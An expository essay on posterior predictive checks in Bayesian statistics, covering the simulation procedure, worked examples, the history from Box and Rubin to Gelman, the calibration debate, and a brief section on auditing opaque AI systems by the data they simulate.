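# Posterior predictive checks as audits of probabilistic models without inspecting inference

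## How a posterior predictive check works

A posterior predictive check tests whether a probabilistic model fits a set of data. An analyst fits the model to the real data, uses it to simulate many data sets of the same kind, and checks whether the real one stands out among them. If it does, some assumption in the model is probably wrong. The method is routine in Bayesian statistics, which expresses uncertainty about unknown quantities as probabilities and revises those probabilities as data come in. The user guides of two common software packages explain it, in Stan's *Posterior and Prior Predictive Checks* and ArviZ's *Prior and Posterior predictive checks*.

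### From prior to prediction

A model describes how data arise and assigns probabilities to possible data sets. Most models contain unknown quantities, called parameters, which statisticians write as θ. Suppose the data are a series of yes/no outcomes, and that under the model the outcomes are independent and each has the same unknown chance, θ, of being a yes.

The prior, p(θ), is the probability given to each possible value of θ before the data arrive. The likelihood, p(y | θ), is the probability of the data y if θ had a particular value. Bayes's theorem multiplies the two to give the posterior, p(θ | y), which holds the probabilities of the different values of θ after the data have come in:

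p(θ | y) ∝ p(y | θ) p(θ)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to": the analyst rescales the product so that the probabilities add up to one.

The inference engine is whatever computes the posterior. For yes/no outcomes, a formula is enough. If every value of θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely beforehand (a uniform prior), then after s yeses and f noes the posterior is the Beta(s + 1, f + 1) distribution, whose average is (s + 1)/(s + f + 2). Larger models rarely have such a formula. *Posterior Predictive Assessment of Model Fitness via Realized Discrepancies* (Gelman, Meng and Stern, 1996) used the Metropolis algorithm to estimate death rates for insured people aged 35 to 64, assuming that the rates rise faster and faster with age. The algorithm moves through the possible values of θ and visits each region about in proportion to its posterior probability. A neural network trained to output approximate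 posteriors is also an inference engine.

The posterior predictive distribution is the distribution of new data that the fitted model implies. Writing yrep for a replicated data set, one simulated from this distribution and of the same form as the real one, the formula is

p(yrep | y) = ∫ p(yrep | θ) p(θ | y) dθ

The integral averages the probability that the model assigns to the data set yrep under each possible θ, weighting each θ by its posterior probability. Values of θ that fit the real data well count for more.

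A replicated data set represents a repeat of the whole experiment with the same number of observations. The lecture slides *BDA lecture 8a* distinguish it from a prediction of the next observation, which they give a different symbol. The difference matters because many flaws in a model show only in how the observations relate to one another.

### The procedure

Nobody needs to solve the integral, since simulation does the same work:

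1. Draw one value of θ from the posterior.
2. With that value, simulate a complete data set yrep.
3. Compute a test statistic T(yrep), a number that summarizes the data set, such as its largest value.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3, usually some thousands of times.
5. Compute the same statistic for the real data, T(y), and see where it falls among the simulated values.

The analyst can finish with a plot or with a number. The usual number is the posterior predictive p-value, the share of replicated data sets whose statistic is at least as large as the observed one:

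p = P(T(yrep) ≥ T(y) | y)

A value near 0 means the observed statistic is larger than the model can easily account for, and a value near 1 means it is smaller. Fitting the model usually takes the most computation, but the analyst has to do that anyway. Gelman and colleagues point out that the analyst can use one batch of simulations to check any number of statistics.

Some users set a threshold, say 5%, and reject the model when the p-value falls below it. They may then reject a correct model, which is a false alarm, or keep a wrong one. The power of a check is the probability that it rejects a wrong model. *Holdout Predictive Checks for Bayesian Model Criticism* (Moran, Blei and Ranganath, 2024) compares checks on both false alarms and power. In the paper, a model is correct when its posterior predictive distribution equals, or approaches, the distribution that the observations come from.

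A check is calibrated if its p-value is uniform (equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1) when the model is correct. A 5% threshold then gives 5% false alarms. Posterior predictive p-values generally lack this property. Tesso and Vehtari (2026) note in *LOO-PIT predictive model checking* that they bunch around one half. The usual explanation is double use of the data, which means fitting the model and checking it on the same data set.

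### Twenty outcomes

A small example, from the textbook *Bayesian Data Analysis* (2013) by Andrew Gelman and five co-authors, shows all the parts at work. Twenty yes/no outcomes arrive in this order, with 1 for yes:

1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0

In the model above, the outcomes are independent, each is a one with probability θ, and θ has a uniform prior. The data contain 7 ones and 13 zeros, so the posterior is Beta(8, 14), with a mean of 8/22, or about 0.36.

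An obvious first statistic is the number of ones. The replicated data sets contain 20 × 8/22 = 7.3 ones on average, and the real data contain 7. The p-value is 0.585, so this check shows no sign of a problem.

No sequence of twenty outcomes could fail the check with this statistic. Whatever the observed count, the posterior shifts to match it, so more than half of the replicated data sets have a count at least as large, and more than half have one at least as small. At a 5% threshold, the check therefore never gives a false alarm, but it also has zero power to detect any flaw. For models of continuous data, ArviZ similarly advises against using the average as the test statistic if the model has a parameter that sets the average, and recommends statistics that the parameters do not control.

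The order of the outcomes is another matter. Ones and zeros come in long runs, and the number of switches between them is only 3. To find how many switches the model leads one to expect, take the 19 neighbouring pairs. If outcomes are independent, a given pair differs with probability 2θ(1 − θ). The average of θ(1 − θ) over the posterior Beta(8, 14) is (8 × 14)/(22 × 23), or 112/506. The expected number of switches is therefore

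19 × 2 × 112/506 = 38 × 112/506 = 8.4

Three is well short of 8.4, and the p-value shows how unusual the shortfall is. In this model it is possible to work it out exactly. A particular sequence with k ones has posterior predictive probability B(8 + k, 34 − k)/B(8, 14), where B is the beta function, a standard integral that any statistics package will evaluate. Adding up the sequences with few switches gives:

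| Switches in the replicated data set | Probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0021 |
| 1 | 0.0015 |
| 2 | 0.0134 |
| 3 | 0.0116 |
| 3 or fewer | 0.0286 |

So only 2.9% of replicated data sets have as few switches as the real one. The formula above counts data sets with at least as many switches, so the p-value is 0.983. (The two shares add to slightly more than one because both include the data sets with exactly three switches.) Simulating 10,000 data sets instead of doing the sum would give the 2.9% to within a few tenths of a percentage point.

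The low number of switches suggests that the independence assumption is wrong, because in these data an outcome tends to match the one before it. The fitted value of θ may still be a good summary of how often ones occur, and someone who needs only that number might not mind the flaw. It would be a problem for predicting the next outcome from the last.

Step 1 is easy to get wrong. The analyst must draw θ once for each data set and use it for all twenty outcomes. Drawing a new θ for each outcome is equivalent to fixing θ at its average of 0.36, which ignores the uncertainty about θ. The replicated data sets then vary too little, and the share with three or fewer switches drops from 2.9% to 0.9%, which makes the real data look more surprising than they are.

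Ladislas Nalborczyk, a psychologist, applied the same statistic in *Checking the asumption of independence in binomial trials using posterior predictive checking* to 90 appointments in a week of laboratory sessions, recording whether each participant turned up. He counted 28 switches between presence and absence. His 10,000 replicated data sets had about 42 on average, and only 71 of them had 28 or fewer. He attributed the clustering to the time of day, since people seemed more likely to miss appointments early in the morning, around lunch and late in the afternoon. A better model could include time of day.

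### Where the check came from

Guttman first proposed comparing data with a posterior predictive distribution in 1967. The idea had little immediate following, and the better-known ancestor is a different check by the statistician George Box. In *Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness* (1980), Box divided a Bayesian model into two factors:

p(y, θ) = p(y) × p(θ | y)

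The second factor is the posterior, which is used to estimate θ. The first, p(y), is the distribution of data that the model implies before any data are observed, and Box used it to criticize the model. His prior predictive check follows the same steps as the posterior predictive check, except that θ is drawn from the prior.

Rubin (1984), in *Bayesianly Justifiable and Relevant Frequency Calculations for the Applied Statistician*, objected to the idea that a Bayesian settles on one model and then only applies Bayes's theorem. He wanted Bayesians to use frequency calculations too, which work out what would happen over repetitions. He kept Box's framework but replaced the prior predictive distribution with the posterior predictive distribution.

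The substitution changes what counts as a repetition. In Box's version nature picks a new θ each time. In Rubin's the experiment runs again with the same θ as before, and since nobody knows that θ, the analyst draws it from the posterior. Rubin's version also lets the analyst hold chosen features of the data fixed, for instance the sample size. The twenty outcomes show how much can hang on this:

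| What the repetition keeps | Expected switches | Data sets with 3 or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| The prior only (Box) | 6.3 | 23% |
| The same unknown θ (Rubin) | 8.4 | 2.9% |
| The same θ, and exactly 7 ones | 9.1 | 0.2% |

Under the prior, θ may well be close to 0 or 1, where nearly all outcomes agree and switches are rare whether or not the outcomes are independent, so three switches look unremarkable. The posterior rules out most of those values. Even so, about seven-tenths of the 2.9% comes from replicated data sets with two ones or fewer, which can't have many switches. Holding the number of ones at 7 excludes these data sets too, and 164 of the 77,520 remaining sequences have three switches or fewer.

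Box's prior predictive check is sometimes stricter than the posterior predictive check. Gelman and colleagues imagined 100 observations from a normal distribution with an unknown centre. The observations averaged 5.1, and the largest was 8.1. To express near-total ignorance about the centre, they used a uniform prior over a huge range, say from −100,000 to 100,000. In the posterior predictive check, 15% of simulated data sets had a larger maximum than the real data, so there was no cause for concern. In the prior predictive check, almost every simulated data set had a maximum in the thousands or more, which made the real data look absurdly small. The fault lay in the prior, which was not meant as a serious forecast and had almost no effect on the estimate. Gelman and colleagues concluded that the choice of check should depend on which hypothetical repetition the analyst cares about. That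 seems right, although the analyst must then make a decision that the p-value alone does not reveal.

The 1996 paper grew out of a problem in medical imaging. A ring of detectors around a patient's head had recorded about six million gamma-ray counts, sorted into 22,464 bins, and the task was to estimate the density of a radioactive tracer in a slice of the brain. The standard measure of misfit, chi-squared, adds up the squared gaps between the observed and expected counts, each divided by its variance. It came to about 30,000. A correct model would almost never give more than about 23,000, so the first model clearly failed, but it was harder to judge an improved model that gave 22,000 or 20,000. Fitting an entire image to the data should bring the misfit well below the number of bins, and no textbook formula gives how far below. Gelman (2014), in *Discussion with Sander Greenland on posterior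 predictive checks*, recalled that this problem gave him the idea of averaging over the posterior to get a comparison distribution. Rubin, his thesis advisor, recognized it as a posterior predictive check. Several journals rejected the paper before *Statistica Sinica* published it.

The paper added the realized discrepancy, a test quantity D(y, θ) that depends on the parameters as well as the data. Chi-squared is an example because its expected counts depend on θ. For each posterior draw of θ, the analyst computes D once with the real data and once with a data set simulated from that θ. The p-value is the share of draws in which the simulated data give the larger value. In the death-rate example the share was 6.3%, which is borderline. The analyst doesn't have to find a best-fitting θ for every simulated data set, which is often slow, but does need access to the draws of θ.

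### The audit question

Ordinary test statistics require no such access, so a reviewer would not need to observe steps 1 and 2 of the procedure. With the simulated data sets and the real data, the reviewer could carry out the other steps without knowing how the inference engine works. Engineers increasingly rely on neural networks whose internal computation nobody can follow in detail. Could reviewers use a posterior predictive check on such an AI system?

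An AI system holds a theory if it has a description of how some data arise that assigns probabilities to possible data sets. The description can be written out or implicit in the system's computation. In practice, the system can simulate new data of that kind or give the probability of data it is shown.

In an audit by predictions, the reviewer sees only a system's predictions and the outcomes. This requires less from the system's developers than the Scientist AI proposal, under which reviewers would also be able to read the system's reasoning. The reviewer still needs whole simulated data sets, because separate forecasts do not determine how the outcomes depend on one another. For example, nobody could work out how many switches to expect from twenty separate forecasts that each give a 36% chance of a one. The reviewer also can't compute realized discrepancies unless the system releases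 a θ with every data set, and a neural network may have nothing inside it that corresponds to θ. The theory and the inference engine together produce the simulated data, so if those data look unlike the real data, the fault may lie with either.

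## The case for judging a model directly by the data it simulates

Rubin, Gelman and their colleagues use posterior predictive checks to find out how a model fails. They assume the model is false, because almost every model in applied work simplifies. They want to know whether its simulated data differ from the real data in ways that would make it unsuitable for its intended use. They argue that a check for this purpose does not need a guaranteed rate of false alarms.

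### Misfit that matters

Gelman and colleagues advised choosing test statistics for checking a whole model according to what the model is for, rather than for high power, which statisticians usually prefer. With enough data an analyst can reject any model, so a rejection may show little more than that the sample was large. In one of their examples, the task was to estimate the total of some quantity in a population from a random sample. Some reasonable-looking models fitted poorly when the test statistic was the sample total, and these models also gave poor estimates of the population total. The same models could estimate the population median very well.

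Some statisticians hold that nobody should reject a model without a better one to replace it. Gelman and colleagues replied that a consumer can refuse a defective product even when the shop has no other, and that a consumer who buys it anyway will still want to know about the defects. Outside reviewers are often in the consumer's position, since they rarely have a rival theory.

Passing a posterior predictive check is only limited evidence for a model, because a model that fits one feature of the data may still be wrong about others. Gelman wrote in 2010 that low power did not worry him because he never treats a failure to reject as acceptance.

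### Newcomb's light

In 1882 the astronomer Simon Newcomb timed light 66 times over a distance of about 7.4 kilometres. R Documentation's *Simon Newcomb's Measurements for the Speed of Light* lists the results as deviations from 24,800 nanoseconds. Sixty-four lie between 16 and 40, and the other two are −2 and −44. *Bayesian Data Analysis* fits a normal distribution with unknown centre and spread to these data and uses the smallest value as the test statistic.

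The measurements average 26.2, with a standard deviation of 10.7. In replicated data sets the smallest of the 66 values usually falls between −10 and 10. Fewer than one replicated data set in a million would contain a value as low as −44. The normal model clearly fails to reproduce the smallest measurement, which suggests using a distribution with longer tails or one that allows for an occasional gross error.

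The textbook's next check tests whether the middle of the data is symmetric by comparing how far the sixth-largest and sixth-smallest values lie from the centre. The p-value from 200 simulations is 0.26, and the textbook concludes that chance could easily explain the asymmetry. In *Post-Processing Posterior Predictive P-values*, Hjort, Dahl and Steinbakk (2005) ran a million simulations and got 0.208. They dispute the conclusion because nobody can tell whether 0.208 is surprising without knowing how such p-values are distributed when the model is correct.

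Neither check could detect the largest problem with Newcomb's data. The accepted speed of light corresponds to 33.0 on his scale. Under the normal model, the central 95% posterior interval for the mean is about 24 to 29, and dropping the two outliers only narrows it to between 26.5 and 29. Some error common to the whole experiment must have pulled the results down. Data simulated from a model fitted to those results have the same error, so comparing them with the results cannot reveal it.

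### The p-value as a prediction

Gelman reads a posterior predictive p-value literally. If it is 0.4, someone who believes the model should expect a 40% chance that the test statistic will be higher when the experiment is repeated. This reading doesn't require p-values to be uniform when the model is correct. In *Two simple examples for understanding posterior p-values* (2013), he gives a case where he thinks a uniform p-value would be misleading.

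The data consist of a single observation, y, from a normal distribution with unknown mean θ and standard deviation 1. The prior for θ is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation A = 100. The observed value is 500, and the test statistic is y.

The posterior mean of θ is A²/(A² + 1) × 500, or 499.95, and its standard deviation is just under 1. A replicated observation has its own noise as well, which brings its standard deviation to about 1.41. The real observation is only 0.05 above the centre of the predictions, so

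p = P(yrep ≥ 500 | y) = Φ(−0.05/1.41) = 0.486

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Nearly any other observation would have given a similar answer. To bring the p-value down to 0.025, y would have to exceed 28,000.

A recalibrated p-value is adjusted to be uniformly distributed when the model, including its prior, is correct. Here it is the probability that the prior and the noise together produce an observation of 500 or more, Φ(−500/√(100² + 1)) ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁷, so the model fails badly by this measure.

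Gelman prefers 0.486. The prior was there only to express vagueness about θ, and one observation was enough to override it. To show what the recalibrated value responds to, he imagines keeping y at 500 and changing A:

| Prior scale A | Posterior mean of θ | Posterior predictive p-value | Recalibrated p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 499.80 | 0.444 | 8 × 10⁻²⁴ |
| 100 | 499.95 | 0.486 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |
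| 500 | 500.00 | 0.499 | 0.16 |
| 5,000 | 500.00 | 0.500 | 0.46 |

The estimate of θ hardly changes, while the recalibrated value shifts from overwhelming evidence against the model to no evidence against it. The evidence against the model doesn't help someone who only wants to estimate θ or predict another measurement of it.

The epidemiologist Sander Greenland drew the opposite lesson in *Discussion with Sander Greenland on posterior predictive checks*. An observation five standard deviations from where the prior put it would make him suspect a recording error or fraud, and he would not want to combine such data with such a prior. If a clerk typed 500 for 5.00, the posterior is worthless, and a p-value of 0.486 would not reveal the error. Gelman agreed that reporting both kinds of check is a good idea but would not require it. An analyst who knows why the prior is so vague can reasonably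 ignore the recalibrated value. An outside reviewer needs both checks more, because they may know neither the reason for the prior nor how the data were recorded.

In *Answering two questions, one about Bayesian post-selection inference* (2024), Gelman pictures a model as a building full of rooms, with each room full of urns and each urn full of data. An analyst can simulate new data from the same urn, from a different urn in the same room, or from a new room. For a model of patients in several hospitals, drawing from the same urn means predicting new patients in the hospitals already studied, and drawing from a different urn means predicting patients in new hospitals. A model may do one well and the other badly. If the hospitals fall into two distinct clusters but the model assumes a single bell curve, then with plenty of data from each hospital it will still predict well for those hospitals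 but poorly for new ones.

In the same post, Gelman notes that two models can have the same posterior and still imply different replicated data. The experimenter in the example might have planned to stop at the thirteenth zero instead of after twenty outcomes. The posterior for θ would be the same, but the replicated data sets would vary in length. A reviewer who doesn't inspect the inference engine therefore still has to know how the data were collected.

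### Checks on values the model filled in

Gelman's 2013 paper also contains an example that counts against his own method. In the model, 1,000 data points come from a normal distribution with unknown mean θ and standard deviation 1, but only 10 of them have been observed. The test statistic is the skewness of all 1,000, which measures how lopsided they are. For each posterior draw of θ, the analyst uses the model to fill in the 990 missing values and then simulates a complete replicated data set.

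The model can hardly fail this check, since 99% of the data treated as real come from the model itself. Suppose the 10 observed values have about the right spread but are strongly lopsided, with a skewness of 2. They raise the skewness of the full 1,000 by only about 0.02. The skewness of two simulated sets of that size typically differs by about 0.11 by chance, so the p-value is about 0.43. Checking only the 10 real values would give a p-value well below 1%. Gelman accepts that the posterior predictive p-value is close to useless here and that recalibration would help.

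A check is generally less able to reveal a model's faults when it uses quantities that the model supplied. Gelman had encountered this problem in regressions with categorical outcomes, where analysts checked an unobserved continuous quantity assumed to underlie the outcome. The noise from filling in that quantity hid the model's faults.

Realized discrepancies are open to the same objection, because they depend on values of θ that come from the fitted model. In an example from the 1996 paper that introduced them, a linear model with 200 parameters is fitted to 250 observations, and the chi-squared misfit at the best-fitting θ is 80. A correct model would give about 50, with a standard deviation of 10, so the misfit is three standard deviations above that and the p-value is about 0.5%. When the analyst uses posterior draws of θ instead, the comparison distribution still centres on 50 but has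 a standard deviation of 30, and the p-value rises to about 16%. In 1996 Gelman and colleagues were inclined to defend the higher p-value, arguing that the misfit might not affect practical conclusions. By 2013 Gelman recommended avoiding realized discrepancies unless they contain very little imputed information.

Checks work best on features of the data that the fitting did not use. In Gelman's *The house is stronger than the foundations*, the applied mathematician Oliver Maclaren explains this with sufficient statistics, the summaries that contain all the information in the data about θ within the model. Fitting uses only those summaries and leaves the rest of the data for checking. For the twenty outcomes, the number of ones is a sufficient statistic, so their order is left for checking.

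A reviewer who sees only a system's output should find out which of the "real" values were measured. If the system filled in missing values or labelled the data itself, its simulations are being compared with data that partly reflect its own assumptions.

### Graphs

Gelman and colleagues recommend plotting the real data alongside the replicated data whenever possible. In the simplest version, analysts put a histogram of the real data on a page with histograms of replicated data sets and see whether the real one stands out. They also overlay smoothed curves, or mark the observed test statistic on a histogram of the simulated ones. For a realized discrepancy, they can plot each simulated value against the corresponding real one, and the share of points above the diagonal is the p-value.

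A graph can show where the misfit is and in which direction. In the death-rate example, the borderline p-value did not show what might be wrong. When Gelman and colleagues plotted nine replicated sets of death rates against the real ones, most of the replicated rates were too high at the oldest ages. They suggested that the insurer had screened out older people at high risk, so the real rates did not keep rising faster with age as the model assumed they would.

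*Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (Gelman and Shalizi, 2010) describes another case in which a graph changed a study's conclusion. Gelman and the political scientist Gary King were studying how redrawing electoral districts affects partisan bias in American state legislatures, meaning the extent to which one party wins more seats than its votes would justify. The standard model assumed that redistricting shifts the bias by a constant amount, so a plot of bias after an election year against bias before it would show two parallel lines, one for states that had redrawn their districts and one for states that had not. In the plotted data, the line was much steeper for the states that had kept their old districts. Bias tended to persist in those states, whereas the main effect of redistricting was to bring bias closer to zero, whichever party it had favoured. The original model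 could not represent this effect.

Such plots have partly replaced the p-value. The lecture slides *BDA lecture 8a*, by Gelman's co-author Aki Vehtari, describe the p-value as "not commonly used", partly because the full distribution of the test statistic contains more information. In his exchange with Maclaren, Gelman wrote that he increasingly regards p-values as a dead end, though he still wants to compare real data with simulations from a posterior predictive distribution.

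### Checking as falsification

Many philosophers and statisticians describe Bayesian inference as a way of learning which theory is probably true. The analyst lists the candidate theories, gives each a prior probability, and updates the probabilities as data arrive. This account has no place for a check that simply rejects a model. In an abstract reproduced in *Gelman at the PSA* (2016), Gelman says this view has blinded many Bayesians to the benefits of checking their models.

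Gelman and Shalizi argue that updating cannot reveal that every candidate is wrong. After n observations, the posterior probability of a value θ is roughly proportional to

p(θ) exp{−n(d(θ) − d*)}

Here d(θ) measures how far the model's distribution under θ is from the one that produces the data, and d* is the smallest distance that any θ achieves. As n grows, the posterior concentrates on values of θ whose distance is close to d*, even if d* is large. For example, if the yes/no outcomes came in long runs, the posterior for θ would narrow around the overall share of ones without ever showing that the assumption of independence was false.

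They compare this to the principal-agent problem in economics, in which someone relies on an agent whose work is hard to monitor. Here the agent is the software that applies Bayes's theorem. It works as though one of the listed values of θ were exactly right, but the scientist who relies on it knows that none of them is. Adding "none of the above" to the list doesn't solve the problem, because nobody knows what probability an unspecified theory gives to the data.

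Their solution is to test the fitted model against the data, in the spirit of the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that science advances by trying to refute its theories. A model's assumptions imply what data sets should look like, so a clear mismatch counts against at least one of them. The prior is one of these assumptions and can be tested with the others. When the data resemble what the model implies, the model gains credit only if the check was severe, meaning that it would probably have exposed the error if it were there. They take the term from the philosopher Deborah Mayo.

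Gelman and Shalizi's own example is about income and voting in the United States. Their first model let states differ in how Republican they were but assumed that income had the same effect in every state. Plots of the fitted model against survey data showed that this assumption was wrong. When they let the effect vary, they found a much wider gap between rich and poor voters in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. They did not calculate the probability that either model was true.

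### Kruschke's reply

Kruschke (2013), in *Posterior predictive checks can and should be Bayesian*, agrees that analysts must look for misfit but wants them to stop using the p-value. He argues that when they notice a pattern the model misses, they should add a term for it and estimate that term.

He illustrates this with 50 simulated data points that follow a curve, plus noise with some extreme values. A straight-line model with normal noise visibly misses the curve. To test for this misfit, he defines a statistic that compares the two end points with the two middle ones, and gets a p-value of 0.116, which most people would not count as a rejection of the model. He then fits a larger model with a term for curvature and a distribution that allows for extreme values. The posterior for the curvature term lies almost entirely between 0.20 and 0.26, well away from zero.

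Next he tries to discredit the larger model, which generated the data. After looking at the plot, he picks out a peculiar twist in the outliers and builds a statistic around it. The p-value is 0.032, so at a 5% threshold he would reject a true model. An analyst can therefore influence the result by trying statistics until one produces a rejection, or by stopping before one does.

Both examples depend on poorly chosen statistics. The curvature statistic ignores 46 of the 50 points, and nobody would have thought of the twist before seeing the data. So readers can't trust a p-value unless they know how the statistic was chosen, which is a serious weakness if the person choosing has a stake in the result. Kruschke's remedy requires the analyst to notice the curvature before adding a term for it, and Kruschke accepts that a predictive check is a good way to notice. The remedy also requires refitting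 the model, which an outside reviewer of a closed system usually can't do.

Kruschke adds that even looking at a plot may be a form of Bayesian inference, since some cognitive scientists describe perception that way. Gelman and Shalizi (2013), in *Rejoinder to discussion of 'Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics'*, took up the suggestion by imagining an AI system that does Bayesian data analysis. Fitting models would be no problem for it, and they could just about picture it expanding them, but they did not see how it would check them without a "homunculus", a little person inside to judge whether the simulated data look like the real data. They were interested in whether Kruschke's idea could help automate that step.

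Gelman and Shalizi also conceded two gaps in their position. Mayo had pointed out that they give no rule for deciding when a discrepancy is large enough to act on, and they admitted struggling with this in their applied work. The statistician Stephen Senn had raised the problem of changing a model after a failed check and then refitting it to the same data. The final model's stated uncertainty does not reflect the search that led to it, and they did not know how much this matters.

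The psychologist Richard Artner asked Gelman a similar question in the 2024 post, saying he had seen no research on how much such a search leads to overfitting. Gelman replied that the adjustments needed in his own applied work would be pretty minor, and that he would rather put the effort into new data, better measurement and external validation.

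## The case for a check with a known false-alarm rate

Gelman treats a posterior predictive p-value as a prediction about the next experiment, so he does not mind that its distribution is not uniform when the model is correct. Other statisticians think such a p-value is no basis for judging a model. Bayarri and Berger argue in *P Values for Composite Null Models* (2000) that using the data twice pulls the p-value towards one half, which leads analysts to keep models they should reject. Robins, van der Vaart and Ventura make the same argument in *Asymptotic Distribution of P Values in Composite Null Models* (2000).

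### A temperature without a scale

Robins and colleagues compare the p-value to a temperature. Someone told that it is 30 degrees outside can't choose between swimming and skiing without knowing whether the scale is Celsius or Fahrenheit. In the same way, a p-value of 0.25 may be ordinary for one model and statistic and nearly impossible for another. Most readers assume the uniform scale, although it is only a convention.

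Bayarri and Berger give an example with only four observations. Under the model, the observations come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and unknown spread, and the test statistic is the distance of their average from 0. The posterior predictive p-value never falls below 0.12, even if all four observations are close to a million. A large average also raises the estimate of the spread, so the average is never more than two estimated standard errors from 0.

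A posterior predictive check can miss an outlier in the same way. Bayarri, Berger and colleagues (2012), in *Lecture 9*, simulated ten observations from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then changed the smallest to −8. The posterior predictive p-value for the smallest value was 0.133. A similar check easily detected Newcomb's −44, but that was one of 66 measurements, and one bad value among ten inflates the estimated spread far more. Bayarri and colleagues consider a missed fault worse than a false alarm at this stage, because after a false alarm the analyst only spends some time looking for a better model.

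It is less obvious that a Bayesian should care about false-alarm rates. Robins and colleagues argue that a check on the model should work whatever the prior is. With enough data the prior hardly matters, so the p-value should at least become uniform as the sample grows. They acknowledge that some Bayesians disagree. Gelman (2010) rejects the phrase "double use" because the posterior predictive distribution conditions on the data "exactly once". He is right about the probability calculation, but the analyst then compares that distribution with a statistic computed from the same data.

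Even a p-value that is uniform when the model is correct is easy to misread as the probability that the model is correct. Bayarri and Berger suggest converting a p-value below about 0.37 into −e p ln p, a lower bound on the odds for the model if it and its unspecified alternatives were considered equally likely beforehand. For p = 0.05 the bound is 0.41, so the evidence against the model is at most about 2.5 to 1. The conversion assumes that the p-value is uniform when the model is correct.

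### How fitting hides misfit

Robins and colleagues worked out how large the effect is in big samples. Take a statistic T that is roughly normal, and scale it so that its variance is 1 when the model is correct. If chance makes T unusually high, the same chance often shifts the estimate of θ, and the fitted model then expects a higher T. Let r² be the share of T's variance that the fitted parameters explain in this way. The p-value's behaviour follows in four steps:

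1. Split the chance variation in T into two uncorrelated parts. The fitted model's expected value of T moves with one part, which has variance r². The remainder, R, has variance 1 − r².
2. The simulated values of T centre on the fitted model's expected value, so only R separates the observed T from that centre.
3. The simulated values have variance 1 + r². The noise in a new data set contributes 1, and the remaining uncertainty about θ contributes r².
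4. The p-value is therefore 1 − Φ(R/√(1 + r²)), where R is √(1 − r²) times a standard normal variable.

Since a normal distribution is symmetric, the p-value behaves like

Φ(cZ), with c² = (1 − r²)/(1 + r²)

where Z is standard normal. Robins and colleagues prove this result in the form (σ² − Ω)/(σ² + Ω), where σ² is the variance of T and Ω is the part that the fitted parameters explain.

The p-value is uniform if r² = 0 and always 0.5 if r² = 1. The number of ones among the twenty outcomes has r² = 1. The table shows some values of r² in between. The two-sided test rejects the model when the p-value is below 0.025 or above 0.975. The last column converts a reported p-value of 0.25 to the uniform scale with the formula 1 − Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − p)/c).

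| r² | False alarms in a nominal 5% two-sided test | A reported 0.25 on the uniform scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 3.0% | 0.23 |
| 0.25 | 1.1% | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.07% | 0.12 |
| 0.75 | 0.00002% | 0.04 |
| 0.98 | practically none | about 10⁻¹¹ |

In one of Robins and colleagues' examples, a regression model contains one predictor and the statistic tests for the influence of another. Here r is the correlation between the two predictors. Analysts rarely report that correlation, and few readers could make the conversion even if they had it.

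The posterior predictive check also loses power. If a calibrated one-sided 5% check would detect a flaw 80% of the time, the same theorem implies that the posterior predictive check detects it 36% of the time when r² = 0.5 and only 3% of the time when r² = 0.75. Converting the p-value to the uniform scale restores the 80% detection rate, because the loss comes from applying the wrong threshold. No conversion helps when r² = 1, since the p-value then contains no information about the model.

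For the number of switches in the twenty outcomes, r² is (1 − 4q)/(1 − 3q) in large samples, where q = θ(1 − θ). At the observed share of ones, r² is about 0.28, so a nominal 5% check would have a false-alarm rate of about 0.9%.

Surprisingly, the cruder plug-in p-value does better than the posterior predictive one. It sets θ to its best estimate and ignores the uncertainty about it, so the simulated values have variance 1 instead of 1 + r², and c² equals 1 − r². At r² = 0.5 the false-alarm rate is 0.6%, still far too low but eight times the posterior predictive rate. Bayarri and Berger therefore prefer the plug-in p-value of the two. Averaging over the posterior usually improves a prediction, but here it widens a comparison distribution that fitting has already moved towards the observed value.

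Realized discrepancies have the same problem. Robins and colleagues show that the same formula applies to them, even when the discrepancy averages zero for every θ. For example, the textbook's check for asymmetry in Newcomb's data gave a p-value of 0.208, and the textbook attributed the asymmetry to chance. Under their expressions, r² is about 0.6 for that check, which changes the p-value to roughly 0.05.

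### Meng's bound

The large-sample formula always gives too few false alarms, but it assumes a roughly normal statistic. Meng (1994) proved a more general limit in *Posterior Predictive P-Values*. If θ is drawn from the prior and the data are then drawn from the model, the probability of a p-value at or below α is at most 2α. A nominal 5% check therefore has a false-alarm rate of at most 10%, and Meng found that the rate is often slightly below 5%.

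The proof starts from the p-value that an analyst would compute if θ were known, which is uniform. The posterior predictive p-value, P, is the average of these p-values over the posterior, and averaging reduces variability. In mathematical terms, E[h(P)] ≤ E[h(U)] for every convex function h, where U is uniform. Choose h(x) to be 2α − x when x is below 2α and 0 otherwise. Then E[h(U)] = 2α². Whenever P ≤ α, h(P) is at least α, so

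α × P(P ≤ α) ≤ 2α²

and dividing by α gives the bound.

*Posterior predictive p-values and the convex order* (2014) proves that some posterior predictive p-values reach the bound, so it can't be tightened in general. An analyst who needs a guarantee can double the p-value before comparing it with the threshold, but these checks usually raise too few alarms already, and doubling makes them even less sensitive. The guarantee also holds only on average over the prior, so the false-alarm rate may be higher for particular values of θ.

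### Removing the statistic from the fit

The simplest remedy is to hold fixed whatever the fitting used. If a sufficient statistic exists, the analyst can compare the real data only with data sets that share its value, and the calculation no longer depends on θ. For the twenty outcomes, the analyst holds the number of ones at 7, and three switches then look much more surprising than they do in the ordinary check.

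Most models have no suitable sufficient statistic. Bayarri and Berger therefore proposed the partial posterior predictive p-value, which removes only the information that the test statistic carries about θ. They divide the likelihood of the whole data set by the likelihood of the statistic's observed value, t:

p(θ | y without t) ∝ p(y | θ) p(θ) / p(t | θ)

The rest of the check is unchanged. The analyst repeatedly draws θ from this partial posterior, simulates a data set, and computes T, then counts how often T is at least as large as t. If the analyst already has draws from the ordinary posterior, they can reuse them by weighting each draw by 1/p(t | θ).

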